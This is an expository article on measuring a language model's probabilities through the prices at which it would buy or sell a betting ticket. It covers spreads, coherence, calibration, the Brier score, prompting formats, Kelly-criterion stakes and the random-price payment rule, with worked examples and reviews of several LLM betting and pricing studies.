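# Eliciting probabilities from language models through buying and selling prices

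## How a betting price expresses a probability

A betting price measures how likely an agent thinks an event is. We ask what the agent would pay for a contract whose value depends on the event, and what it would charge to sell one, rather than asking for a probability directly. Philosophers and statisticians developed this method for people about a century ago. It can also be used with large language models, because a model can name a price as easily as a percentage. Let E be the event that it rains in London tomorrow, and let a *ticket* on E pay 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model would pay at most 0.40 for a ticket and accept no less than 0.46 to sell one. What probability of rain do these two prices imply?

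The model's probability need not lie between its buying and selling prices, and if it does, it may be closer to one than to the other. The natural guess of 0.43, halfway between the prices, may therefore be wrong.

### The ticket and its trades

The *buying price* is the most an agent would pay for a ticket. Traders call it the bid, and economists call it willingness to pay. The *selling price* is the least the agent would accept for one (the ask, or willingness to accept). The *spread* is the selling price minus the buying price, here 0.06.

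Selling can mean two things. In an *owned-ticket sale*, the agent already holds a ticket and gives it up for a sure price. In a *short sale*, the agent holds no ticket. It receives the price now and owes 1 if E happens, roughly like a bookmaker who has taken a bet. The 0.46 in the example is a short-sale price.

A short sale looks like the opposite of a purchase, but it is itself a purchase, of a ticket on the opposite event. Write s for the price and compare what the agent ends up with:

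| Trade | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sell short a ticket on E at price s | s − 1 | s |
| Buy a ticket on not-E at price 1 − s | 0 − (1 − s) = s − 1 | 1 − (1 − s) = s |

The rows agree in both columns, so the two trades are one bet under two descriptions. At s = 0.46 the agent loses 0.54 if it rains and gains 0.46 if it stays dry. A model that wants at least 0.46 to sell rain short should therefore pay at most 0.54 for a ticket on no rain. Its buying prices for rain and for no rain then add up to 0.94, although the two tickets together pay exactly 1 whatever the weather. The missing 0.06 is the spread. (The identity concerns money only. Whether a model in fact answers the two descriptions alike is something to test.)

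Suppose the agent cares only about expected money, and let p be its probability for E. Buying at price b gains p − b on average, so the agent buys as long as b is no higher than p. Selling short at s gains s − p on average, so the agent sells short as long as s is no lower than p. An agent that already owns the ticket expects p from keeping it and gets s from selling it, so it also sells as long as s is no lower than p. The buying price and both kinds of selling price therefore equal p, and the spread is zero.

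The model in the example is therefore either not an agent of this kind or not quoting its thresholds accurately. Equal prices would not show that it is such an agent, because an agent that gives an outcome of probability p a decision weight other than p can quote the same price for buying and selling, and that price would misstate p.

### One price for both sides

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the idea of probability as a betting rate. As Donald Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death at the age of 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition by 1928 and published first, in 1930. Gillies bases his presentation largely on de Finetti's longer 1937 work, *La prévision*.

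Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring belief by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, because people have practically no feeling about the things they are surest of. A bet is an action with a number attached, so one can propose a bet to a person and "see what are the lowest odds which he will accept". To the objection that betting is a special activity, Ramsey replied that anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

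De Finetti required that one price serve for both buying and selling. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B for a rate q on the event E, and only afterwards chooses a stake S. Mr B pays qS and receives S if E happens. The psychologist may choose a negative S, which makes Mr B the seller. Mr B would name a low rate if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which he will do, his safest course is to name the probability he believes E has. Gillies compares him to a jobber, a stock exchange dealer who has to value a share without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell, but concedes that real jobbers quote two prices.

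*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a language model's probabilities as betting prices. If a model assigns probability q to an event, a bet with stake S has a net payoff of S(1 − q) if the event happens and −Sq if it does not. S is positive for a buyer and negative for a seller.

The theorems that turn betting rates into probabilities assume that the agent will both buy and sell the ticket at a single price. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes this condition as easy to overlook. Without it, the agent has only a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and does not trade at prices between them. The model in the example would neither buy nor sell at 0.43.

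An agent can have good reasons to refuse to name a single price. In *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, Edward Leamer (1986) considered asking researchers to bet on the conclusions of their papers. He expected few of them to agree to de Finetti's terms, which he thought unfair to whoever sets the price, because the other party sees the price and then chooses whether to buy or sell. He proposed that researchers publish a bid and an ask instead, and he quoted the first pair himself, bidding 0.00001 and asking 0.02 on the proposition that some journal would adopt the scheme by 1990.

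The gap between an agent's buying and selling prices can be interpreted in more than one way. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) describes a forecaster who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. The forecaster should be willing to accept either of two bets, one that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, and one that wins $6 on tails and loses $4 on heads. This amounts to buying a ticket that pays $10 on heads for $4, or selling it short for $6. Kythe, a programmer who works in finance, gives equivalent prices in a blog post about trading-floor habits, where a trader who would buy a $100 contract on heads for $40 and sell it for $60 is "40 at 60". But Kythe's traders may be quite sure that the chance of heads is one half. They widen their quotes because whoever accepts may know something they don't, or may fail to pay. It is impossible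 to tell from the two prices alone whether the gap is a range of probabilities, like the forecaster's, or a margin of safety around a single probability, like the trader's.

### Odds, coherence, calibration and the Brier score

The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The buying price of 0.40 gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and log-odds of about −0.41. The selling price of 0.46 gives odds of about 0.85 and log-odds of about −0.16. Log-odds are zero at a probability of one half. Replacing E with not-E reverses their sign, so if E has probability 0.40, not-E has probability 0.60 and log-odds of about +0.41.

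Log-odds are useful for comparing spreads between buying and selling prices, because a plain difference in prices can hide a large difference in odds near 0 and 1. Leamer's spread of 0.02 makes his opinion look sharper than the model's, which has a spread of 0.06, but in log-odds his spread is 7.6 and the model's is 0.25. The odds implied by Leamer's asking price were about two thousand times those implied by his bid.

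A set of probabilities or prices is *coherent* if it agrees with some single probability distribution. If a model gives 0.30 to a home win and 0.25 to a draw, it must give 0.55 to the home side avoiding defeat to be coherent. The buying prices for rain and no rain, 0.40 and 0.54, are not coherent because they do not add up to 1. However, they do not let a trader take a sure profit from the model, which would require a buying price above the selling price.

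Coherence requires only that a model's probabilities be consistent with one another. *Calibration* is the agreement of those probabilities with how often events happen. For example, if a model gives 0.70 to each of fifty events, about thirty-five of them should happen. A model can be perfectly coherent and still badly calibrated, for instance if it answers 0.90 for rain and 0.10 for no rain every day in a city where it rains on half the days.

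A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. In a city where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 0.50 every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* distinguishes this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it does not), averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.43 scores 0.57² ≈ 0.32 if it rains and 0.43² ≈ 0.18 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 0.50 scores 0.25. One who says 0.90 on half the days and 0.10 on the others, and is calibrated at both levels, averages 0.09.

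### Two different goals

A researcher who collects prices from a model may want to learn the probability that the model acts on, while a forecaster who collects the same prices may want only a number that matches how often such events happen. A price can easily meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

Suppose 45 of a hundred events happen, and a model acts on a probability of 0.60 for each. If it quotes 0.60 as both its buying and selling price, its prices exactly match the probability behind its choices but are poor forecasts. Suppose a second model also acts on 0.60 but, out of caution, offers no more than 0.45 for any ticket. Its buying price is perfectly calibrated, but reading that price as the model's probability would give an error of 0.15. Outcomes can show that the first model's forecasts are poor, but only the second model's other choices can reveal its caution.

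Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, similarly distinguish measuring a model's *credence*, its degree of confidence in a proposition, from merely eliciting calibrated numbers from it. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean this literally, as a claim about an internal state, but they find the evidence that language models have such states inconclusive. Betting prices allow a more modest claim. On the behaviourist reading, a credence is whatever number, together with how much the agent values each outcome, explains the agent's choices. "The probability the model acts on" can mean only this number, though the model's choices must still be consistent enough for some number to fit them.

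Experiments suggest that the gap between the two goals is real. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and later choose between giving a fictitious user the answer and replying "I don't know". He measured how well the confidence ratings separated given answers from withheld ones, and right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two question sets, numerical ratings separated given from withheld answers better than right from wrong ones, by a median of 0.20. For a measure computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, the median difference was only 0.02.

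Some gap of this kind would appear even if the ratings held only information about correctness, as long as the model abstained whenever its rating was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that they shared with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. Nothing was at stake in the decision to commit, so this is not evidence about prices. It does show that a model's number can predict what the model will do much better than it predicts what is true.

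### Why ask for a price

Asking the model how likely rain is would be simpler, but the usual objection is that the answer may have no connection with anything else the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent that sincerely holds a miscalibrated belief from a model whose stated probabilities do not reflect what governs its decisions, and notes that fine-tuning could produce such distorted statements. A price is tied more closely to the model's behavior because it is a statement about which trades the model would accept.

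A language model's betting price is only loosely tied to a probability, because the price, like a stated probability, is text, and usually no money changes hands. Inferring a probability from the price also requires an assumption about how the model values money, and Yamin and colleagues consider any specific assumption of that sort hard to justify for language models. Their test avoids this assumption by checking whether the model's action helps predict a diagnosis once its stated probability is known. If the stated probability sums up everything the model knows about the diagnosis, the action should not help. In their clinical tasks it did, but only a little for the strongest models.

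*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence. It inferred a model's underlying belief from a large number of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single direct question about the probability could recover. The question recovered over 90% for the best models and considerably less for weak ones. A direct question therefore already does well with a strong model, and prices are worth using only if they improve on it.

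Asking for both a buying and a selling price provides a check that a single probability does not. An answer of 0.43 for rain doesn't show whether the model would buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.46, or buy at 0.20 and sell at 0.66. *From Prompts to Posteriors* checks stated probabilities by asking about E and not-E separately and seeing whether the answers add up to 1. A shortfall in that sum is an error, but a spread between prices may be a sensible response to doubt or to risk. It is often possible to find out which, for example by offering the model a ticket on drawing a red ball from an urn with 43 red balls in 100. If it quotes 0.40 and 0.46 there too, the same spread on rain can be explained without uncertainty about the weather.

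## Ways of asking a language model for a price

A researcher can ask a model to name a price, offer it trades and record which ones it accepts, or give it a bankroll and let it choose how much to bet. These methods can give different prices, and some of their failures look like a gap between buying and selling prices. Most published measurements concern everyday trade-offs or gambles with known chances rather than tickets on uncertain events, but the same question formats can be used for tickets with little change.

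### An open quote

The shortest prompt describes the ticket and asks for a number, such as "This ticket pays $1 if it rains in London tomorrow and nothing otherwise. What is the most you would pay for it?" A prompt for a selling price must also specify whether the model already holds the ticket or will owe the $1 if it rains.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) tested open quotes on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt listed a gamble's outcomes and their chances, asked for the smallest sum the model would take instead, and invited it to think step by step. Across 56 gambles from a well-known experiment on people, nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were at or close to the expected value.

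A model that can multiply will use arithmetic to price a ticket when the question gives the probability that it pays out. If the ticket is a bet on rain and no probability is given, the model has to supply one. If it has room to reason, it may write down 43% and then quote a price of 0.43, which only repeats that probability.

Another problem is that a model may imitate the way people usually bargain, opening low as a buyer and high as a seller, since nothing in the bare question makes its true limit the best answer. A payment rule that draws the trading price at random can fix this.

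### Accept-or-reject offers

The researcher can ask yes-or-no questions instead of asking for the limit directly. For example, they can offer the ticket at 0.35, ask whether the model would buy it, and repeat the question at other prices.

One prompt can contain all the offers. Ross, Kim and Lo used such lists in two rounds. The model first accepted or rejected seven widely spaced sums, then answered a finer list between the two sums where its answer had changed. They took the midpoint of the final gap as its price. For a ticket, the first round might offer prices of 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, and the model might buy at 0.35 but not at 0.50. If it then bought at 0.400 but not at 0.425 in a second round with steps of 0.025, its buying price would be about 0.41.

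*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* replaced the list of sums to accept or reject with an open question asking the model to name its own price, because GPT-4o often misread the size of negative amounts. When the prompt also gave it a personality, GPT-4o often accepted every sum or rejected every sum, so there was no switch in its answers from which to infer a price.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, usually presented each offer as a separate decision instead, without revealing that there were others, so that the model could not infer a sensible answer from the range of offers. In their basic test, the model chose between a sure sum of 5 to 15 tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They offered each of the eleven sums 50 times.

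The repetition matters because a model's answer can change from one sample to the next. The share of samples in which it accepts is its *acceptance rate* at that price. In the following invented example, a model receives 20 separate offers of the rain ticket at each of five prices:

| Price offered | Accepted, out of 20 | Acceptance rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
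| 0.35 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The fitted rates come from a logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of acceptance fall in a straight line as the price r rises. If P is the probability of accepting, then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − br.

The observed answers are most probable when a ≈ 13.83 and b ≈ 33.93. The curve crosses 50% where a − br = 0, so the model's buying price is r = a/b ≈ 0.408. Its standard error is about 0.009, so a hundred answers are enough to estimate the price to within roughly 0.02. The method is the same for a selling price, except that the curve rises with the price instead of falling.

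The 55% acceptance rate at a price of 0.40 means only that the model is almost undecided about that trade, not that it gives rain a 55% probability. If the model's limit varies a little from sample to sample, the price it accepts in half of the samples is the median of those limits, and it should match the median of many open quotes. If it doesn't, at least one of the two formats is affecting the price.

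*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) fitted such curves to find how much money six models would accept to make a user wait, walk, go hungry or suffer pain, offering 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000. Some models tended to reject exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, in a sharp break from their other answers. Most also turned down or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, and when asked to explain, they often called such offers suspicious. A model might refuse a rain ticket offered at 0.01 for the same reason, and a curve fitted to such refusals would give the wrong price.

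The fitting procedure can also return a price when the model's answers give no basis for one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred what models would pay for hotel features from their choices between pairs of rooms. They had to leave out several smaller models, some of which always picked the option listed first or appeared to prefer higher prices. If a model always picks the first option and half the prompts list "buy" first, it accepts 50% of the offers at every price, so the fitted curve is flat and its crossing point is meaningless. Researchers should check the curve's slope before reading a price from it.

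Frontier models tend to have very steep curves. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of them switch completely from one offer to the next. In one test, their estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 9.50 tokens, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers almost the whole gap between offers of 9 and 10. Narrowing that interval much would require offers between 9 and 10, because repeating the same offers would add little.

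### A bisection search

A bisection search concentrates its offers near the highest price the model will pay. It starts with the range 0 to 1 and offers the ticket at the midpoint. If the model buys, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Seven offers narrow the range to a width of 1/128, or less than 0.01. A list of prices with that spacing would need 127 offers.

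The drawback is that the search never returns to a half it has discarded. The model in the invented example still buys at 0.50 about 4% of the time, and whenever it does, the search ends with a price above 0.50. Taking the majority of five samples at each step cuts that risk to less than 0.1%. Mistakes near the limit are more common but cause smaller errors, because the search then ends close to the price where the mistake occurred.

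Each offer should go in a fresh context, since a model that sees the earlier offers can infer the direction of the search. The usual starting prices of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75 are round numbers, and given what Cedro and colleagues found, it seems safer to shift them slightly.

### Two prices in one answer

A researcher can ask the model to act as a market maker and quote a buying price and a short-sale price together, so one call gives the spread. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) includes a related prompt for agents that trade on Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts. Each contract pays $1, prices run from 1 to 99 cents, and the agent can buy or sell on either the YES or the NO side.

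That prompt also contains two things that a researcher measuring probabilities should leave out. The first is an explanation that a YES price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%, which gives the model the conversion that the researcher wants to observe. The second is a list of fees, the highest of which is 7% × r(1 − r), or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. With that fee, an agent that cares only about expected money and gives the event a probability of 0.50 would buy only at about 48 cents or less and sell only at about 52 cents or more.

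Even with a clean prompt, two prices in one answer are not independent measurements. The model generates the selling price with the buying price already in its context, and may just add a usual margin. Its training data also presumably includes many market quotes, in which the bid is below the ask, so asking for both prices in one answer could easily hide a reversed spread.

### Buying E and buying not-E

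Selling a ticket on E short is the same bet as buying one on not-E, so a researcher can get both the buying price and the short-selling price without mentioning a sale. The researcher asks the model, in separate contexts, what it would pay for a ticket on rain and for a ticket on no rain. Subtracting the second answer from 1 gives the short-selling price for the rain ticket. This method can't give a price for selling a ticket the model already owns. Both prompts use the same wording about buying, but if the model tended to bid low, both answers would be lower and there would still be a spread between the buying and short-selling prices.

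The two tickets must cover every outcome exactly once. In football, if one ticket pays when Brazil beats Norway, the other must pay when Norway wins or the match is drawn. Both prompts must also define a win in the same way. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models bet on all 104 matches of the tournament and settled the bets on the score after 90 minutes, so a team that won on penalties counted as having drawn. If only one prompt gives such a rule, the two tickets may overlap or leave an outcome uncovered.

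### A stake from a bankroll

A researcher can also fix the price and let the model choose how much to bet. They can then infer a probability from the stake only if they know the model's betting rule. The best-known rule is the Kelly criterion of 1956, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and therefore its long-run growth rate.

Take a bankroll of 1 and a ticket at price r, and let f be the fraction of the bankroll that the agent spends. It gets f/r tickets, so it ends with 1 − f + f/r if E happens and 1 − f if it does not. Its expected log wealth is

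p ln(1 − f + f/r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives, for p above r,

f = (p − r)/(1 − r), and therefore p = r + f(1 − r).

An agent with a probability of 0.55 for rain would spend 0.15/0.60 = 25% of its bankroll on tickets at 0.40. A researcher can recover the probability from that stake as 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55. If p is below r, the agent buys nothing, so a stake of zero shows only that p is no higher than the price. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) gives the Kelly bet at price m as (p − m)/(m(1 − m)), measured in tickets instead of money, so multiplying it by the price gives f.

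The same belief leads to different stakes under other betting rules. The trading agents in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) bet a quarter of the Kelly amount because their probabilities are estimates. With p at 0.55, such an agent would stake 6.25% of its bankroll, and the formula would wrongly give p as 0.4375. An agent that cares only about expected money stakes as much as it can whenever p is above r, however small the difference. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* also gives conditions under which a bettor with a target and a deadline does better by departing from Kelly, for instance by betting less when ahead of schedule.

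If a model bets by an unknown rule under which the stake rises with the probability it assigns to winning, the stakes give only the order of its confidence across bets. At even odds, stakes of 10, 20 and 80 could correspond to probabilities of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.58, or equally to 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99.

Even the order of a bettor's probabilities can be inferred from its stakes only if all the tickets have the same price. A Kelly bettor stakes about 12% of its bankroll on an outsider to which it gives a probability of 0.25 at a price of 0.15, but only 5% on a favourite with a probability of 0.80 at a price of 0.79. Ding and colleagues let each model stake up to $100 on a match and report no rule for sizing the bets. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8, which staked more on unlikely results that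 it considered underpriced. A Kelly bettor might do the same, so the negative correlation is not by itself a sign of confusion, although Claude did lose 18% of the money it staked. Ding and colleagues call Grok's betting Kelly-like, but a Kelly bettor should respond mainly to its advantage over the market's probability, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the advantage it claimed.

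In one version of the format, the agent must divide its whole bankroll between E and not-E. If it puts a fraction f on E at price r, it ends with f/r times its bankroll if E happens and (1 − f)/(1 − r) times if E does not. Its expected log wealth is highest when f equals its probability p, whatever the price. *KellyBench* (2026) describes this proportional betting as the optimal strategy in Kelly's canonical model. The share on E is then the agent's probability, but again only if the agent maximises expected log wealth.

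### Todasco's betting experiment

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether the size of a model's bets shows how confident it is. Todasco used GPT-5 to generate 100 mathematics and logic questions and checked the answers with code. Six models answered the questions. Gemma 2 2B got 22% right and Claude 3 Haiku 38%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R2 and DeepSeek R1 scored between 90% and 97%.

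Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted which of the six answering models would get each question right. They saw the question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predicting models learned the results after each round.

In the control condition, the predicting models answered only yes or no. In the betting condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction at even odds. They started with 1,000,000 coins and were told to maximise their bankroll. Each model completed three runs per condition, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

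Accuracy was 79.1% in the control condition and 81.5% with betting. With only nine runs on each side, the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose more over the four rounds with betting, by 12.0 percentage points against 2.9 (p = 0.011), partly because the betting runs started lower. The larger bets were also more often right:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
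| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The Kelly formula cannot turn these stakes into probabilities. At even odds, which correspond to a price of 0.50, a stake of 40,000 coins from the opening bankroll would imply a probability of only 0.52. The game also did not allow ordinary Kelly stakes, because each model had to make 150 bets per round with a total no larger than its bankroll. This limited the average bet in the opening round to about 6,700 coins.

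Part of the pattern may arise because bankrolls and accuracy both grew over time. The average bankroll had reached 4.3 million coins by the start of the final round, and accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Later bets could therefore be larger and more accurate even if stakes within a round were unrelated to confidence. This does not explain the 98.8% accuracy, which is well above even the final round's average. Among the 871 smallest bets, 150 came from a round in which Qwen staked one coin on every prediction, so they don't show which predictions it trusted more.

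Todasco ran the experiment by hand through web interfaces and calls it a pilot. Three betting runs slightly exceeded their bankroll limit, and he replaced a fourth predicting model, Kimi K2 Thinking, because it never finished a betting run. No condition asked for a probability, so the experiment cannot show that a stake is more informative than a stated probability.

### Contexts, sampling and refusals

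A researcher can ask a model for both prices in one context or for each in a fresh context, whereas a person remembers the first price while quoting the second. In a shared context, the model may copy its earlier quote, so a spread of zero is weak evidence that it has a single valuation. Agreement between fresh contexts is better evidence. But the model may also make a new forecast of the rain in each fresh context, and a difference between two forecasts looks like a spread. Giving the same weather report in both prompts and taking many samples should reduce this problem.

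Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two designs for their accept-or-reject offers. The gamble had an expected value of 10 tokens. Putting all eleven offers in one context changed Claude Opus 5's price for the gamble by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the sure sum and the gamble changed it by 0.95. Neither change affected the prices given by Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6.

The *sampling temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable word, so repeating a prompt adds almost no information and acceptance rates jump straight from 1 to 0. These answers are not necessarily robust. Cedro and colleagues found a case where changing one blank space in the prompt switched Gemini 2.0 Flash from accepting to rejecting. Some models do not let users set the temperature, which is why Reusens and colleagues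 left out the GPT-5 family.

For a model that answers yes or no without reasoning, temperature should not move the 50% price. If the log-odds of "yes" are z at temperature 1, they are z/T at temperature T. Raising T flattens the acceptance curve, but z/T is zero at the same price as z. If the model reasons before answering, temperature may move the 50% price because it also changes the reasoning.

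Reasoning before answering can change the price substantially. When Cedro and colleagues asked for reasoning first, the price of an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €3.23 for GPT-4o and from €7.95 to €0.55 for Mixtral 8x22B. The strange rejections of round sums and free money became much rarer, but the boundary between acceptance and rejection became noisier. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier OpenAI models came closer to the expected value when they reasoned, probably because they could calculate it. If a model gives only its answer, the price is less likely to repeat a probability it has just written down, but its choices may be more erratic. Several frontier models also do not let users turn reasoning off.

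A model may also refuse to bet. Ding and colleagues told their models that the money was virtual and not to refuse. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so often. It refused up to a third of the calls for some gambles presented without a story. On one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

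Counting refusals as rejections can create a spread between the buying and selling prices where none exists. Suppose the model in the invented example refuses 30% of all calls, whatever the price. Its overall acceptance rate then reaches 50% at the price where it accepts about 71% of the offers it answers, which lowers the buying price from 0.408 to 0.381. If the selling curve were equally steep, the selling price would rise by 0.027, so the refusals alone would add about 0.054 to the spread. Excluding refusals solves the problem only if the model refuses equally often at every price.

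## Payment rules that reward an honest price

A buyer who must pay the price they name has a reason to name less than the ticket is worth to them. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, removed that reason by setting the trading price at random. Their rule makes an honest price the best one to name, at least for an agent that cares about the payment and evaluates gambles in a standard way, though either condition may fail for a language model.

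### How the rule works

To buy a ticket under the rule, the agent names a price b. The researcher then draws a random price r. If r is below b, the agent buys the ticket and pays r. Otherwise there is no trade. The named price determines which random prices the agent accepts, but doesn't affect how much it pays when it buys.

Experimenters have mostly used the rule when subjects sell a gamble they already own. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) describes this version. The subject names the smallest sum they would accept for the gamble. If a randomly drawn offer is at least that high, they receive the full offer; otherwise they play the gamble.

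Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.30 and maximizes expected money. If it names 0.20, it doesn't buy the ticket when r falls between 0.20 and 0.30, although buying at those prices would make money on average. If it names 0.40, it buys when r falls between 0.30 and 0.40 and loses money on average. At every other price, it does the same as if it had named 0.30. This argument holds however the researcher draws r, provided that r can fall in those ranges.

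The size of the incentive does depend on the draw. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gain for an agent with probability p is

∫₀ᵇ (p − r) dr = pb − b²/2.

The slope of this expression is p − b, so the gain is highest at b = p, where it equals p²/2. Naming any other price forgoes (p − b)²/2. For p = 0.30:

| Price named | Expected gain | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
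| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1.00 | −0.200 | 0.245 |

The incentive is weak near the best price. On a $1 ticket, an error of 0.10 costs half a cent, which may not justify the effort of working out a better price. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that the rule can give poor estimates of what a population would pay when it takes people effort to learn their own values. The paper proposes first asking participants to predict the average price that others will name, with a bonus for accuracy that the researcher can make as large as necessary.

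The rule is closely related to the Brier score. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Averaged over the draws of r, the agent's gain once the weather is known is xb − b²/2. Because x² = x, this can be rewritten as

xb − b²/2 = ½[x − (b − x)²].

The last term, (b − x)², is the Brier score of the forecast b. The agent cannot influence x, so it earns the most by minimising its expected Brier score. With a price of 0.30, it gains 0.255 if it rains and loses 0.045 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.045 when the chance of rain is 30%. The researcher could pay these amounts directly and skip the random draw. An agent that cares only about expected money would name the same price either way, but a risk-averse agent might name a different one.

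### Two quotes

The same draw can reward a buying price b and a short-sale price s together. The agent buys at r if r is below b, sells short at r if r is above s, and does not trade if r lies between the two. A short sale gains r − p on average, so selling adds

∫ₛ¹ (r − p) dr = (1 − s²)/2 − p(1 − s)

to the expected gain. The slope with respect to s is p − s, so the best short-sale price is also p. An agent that cares only about expected money should therefore quote b = s = p, and any other pair of quotes forgoes

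(p − b)²/2 + (s − p)²/2.

For p = 0.30, the best quotes earn 0.045 from buying and 0.245 from selling, or 0.290 in total. Quotes of 0.20 and 0.40 earn 0.010 less. An agent with a probability of 0.43 would lose only 0.0009 by giving the opening example's quotes of 0.40 and 0.46, so even an agent that wanted the money would have little reason to close the spread.

The payments also don't discourage a reversed spread. Suppose the agent bids 0.40 and asks 0.20. When r falls between them, it both buys and sells at r, and the two trades cancel. Its payments are therefore the same as if it had bid 0.20 and asked 0.40.

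If the agent quotes a single price q for both sides, its total gain, averaged over the draw, is ½ − (q − x)². This is de Finetti's arrangement, except that a random price, rather than the psychologist, determines the direction of the bet.

### Where the rule fails

An honest price need not equal a probability. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that scoring rules make truthful reports the best choice only for people who are neutral towards risk. The random-price rule still draws an honest price from a risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility, but the most such an agent would pay for a ticket is less than p. (Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, rather than in money, avoids this problem.)

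Agents that do not maximise expected utility may not even name an honest price. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure sum that an agent values as much as the gamble. In *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, Karni and Safra (1987) proved that the rule reveals this sum if and only if the agent's preferences fit expected utility theory. To argue that an honest price is best, we compare the ticket with a sure sum at one value of r at a time. This is valid only if the agent's ranking of the two does not depend on what would have happened at other values of r, a condition called the *independence axiom*. Without it, we have to treat naming a price as choosing one large lottery that combines the draw of r with the outcome of the ticket.

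The failure can be large. Take an agent that values a lottery by squaring its chance of receiving more than each amount t, then integrating over t from 0 to 1. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying 1 is worth 0.5² = 0.25 to this agent, so it would part with the ticket for any larger sum. Now let it sell the ticket under the random-price rule with r uniform. If it names s, its chance of receiving more than t is 1 − s/2 for t below s, and 1 − t + s/2 for t above s. The value of the whole arrangement is

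s(1 − s/2)² + ⅓[(1 − s/2)³ − (s/2)³],

which is highest at s = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The agent would do best to name 0.38 although it would accept 0.25, and neither number is its probability.

In experiments on *preference reversal*, people put a higher price on one gamble but chose the other when offered both. This looked like inconsistent preferences. Loomes and colleagues explain that economists took Karni and Safra's result seriously because it suggested that the pricing rule might be responsible. They therefore ran an experiment that used only choices. They still found systematic cycles, in which people preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, so the pricing rule cannot be the whole explanation.

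Offering the ticket at one fixed price and asking for a yes or no avoids Karni and Safra's difficulty, because no price is drawn at random. This is a reason to use the accept-or-reject format if a model's choices might depart from expected utility.

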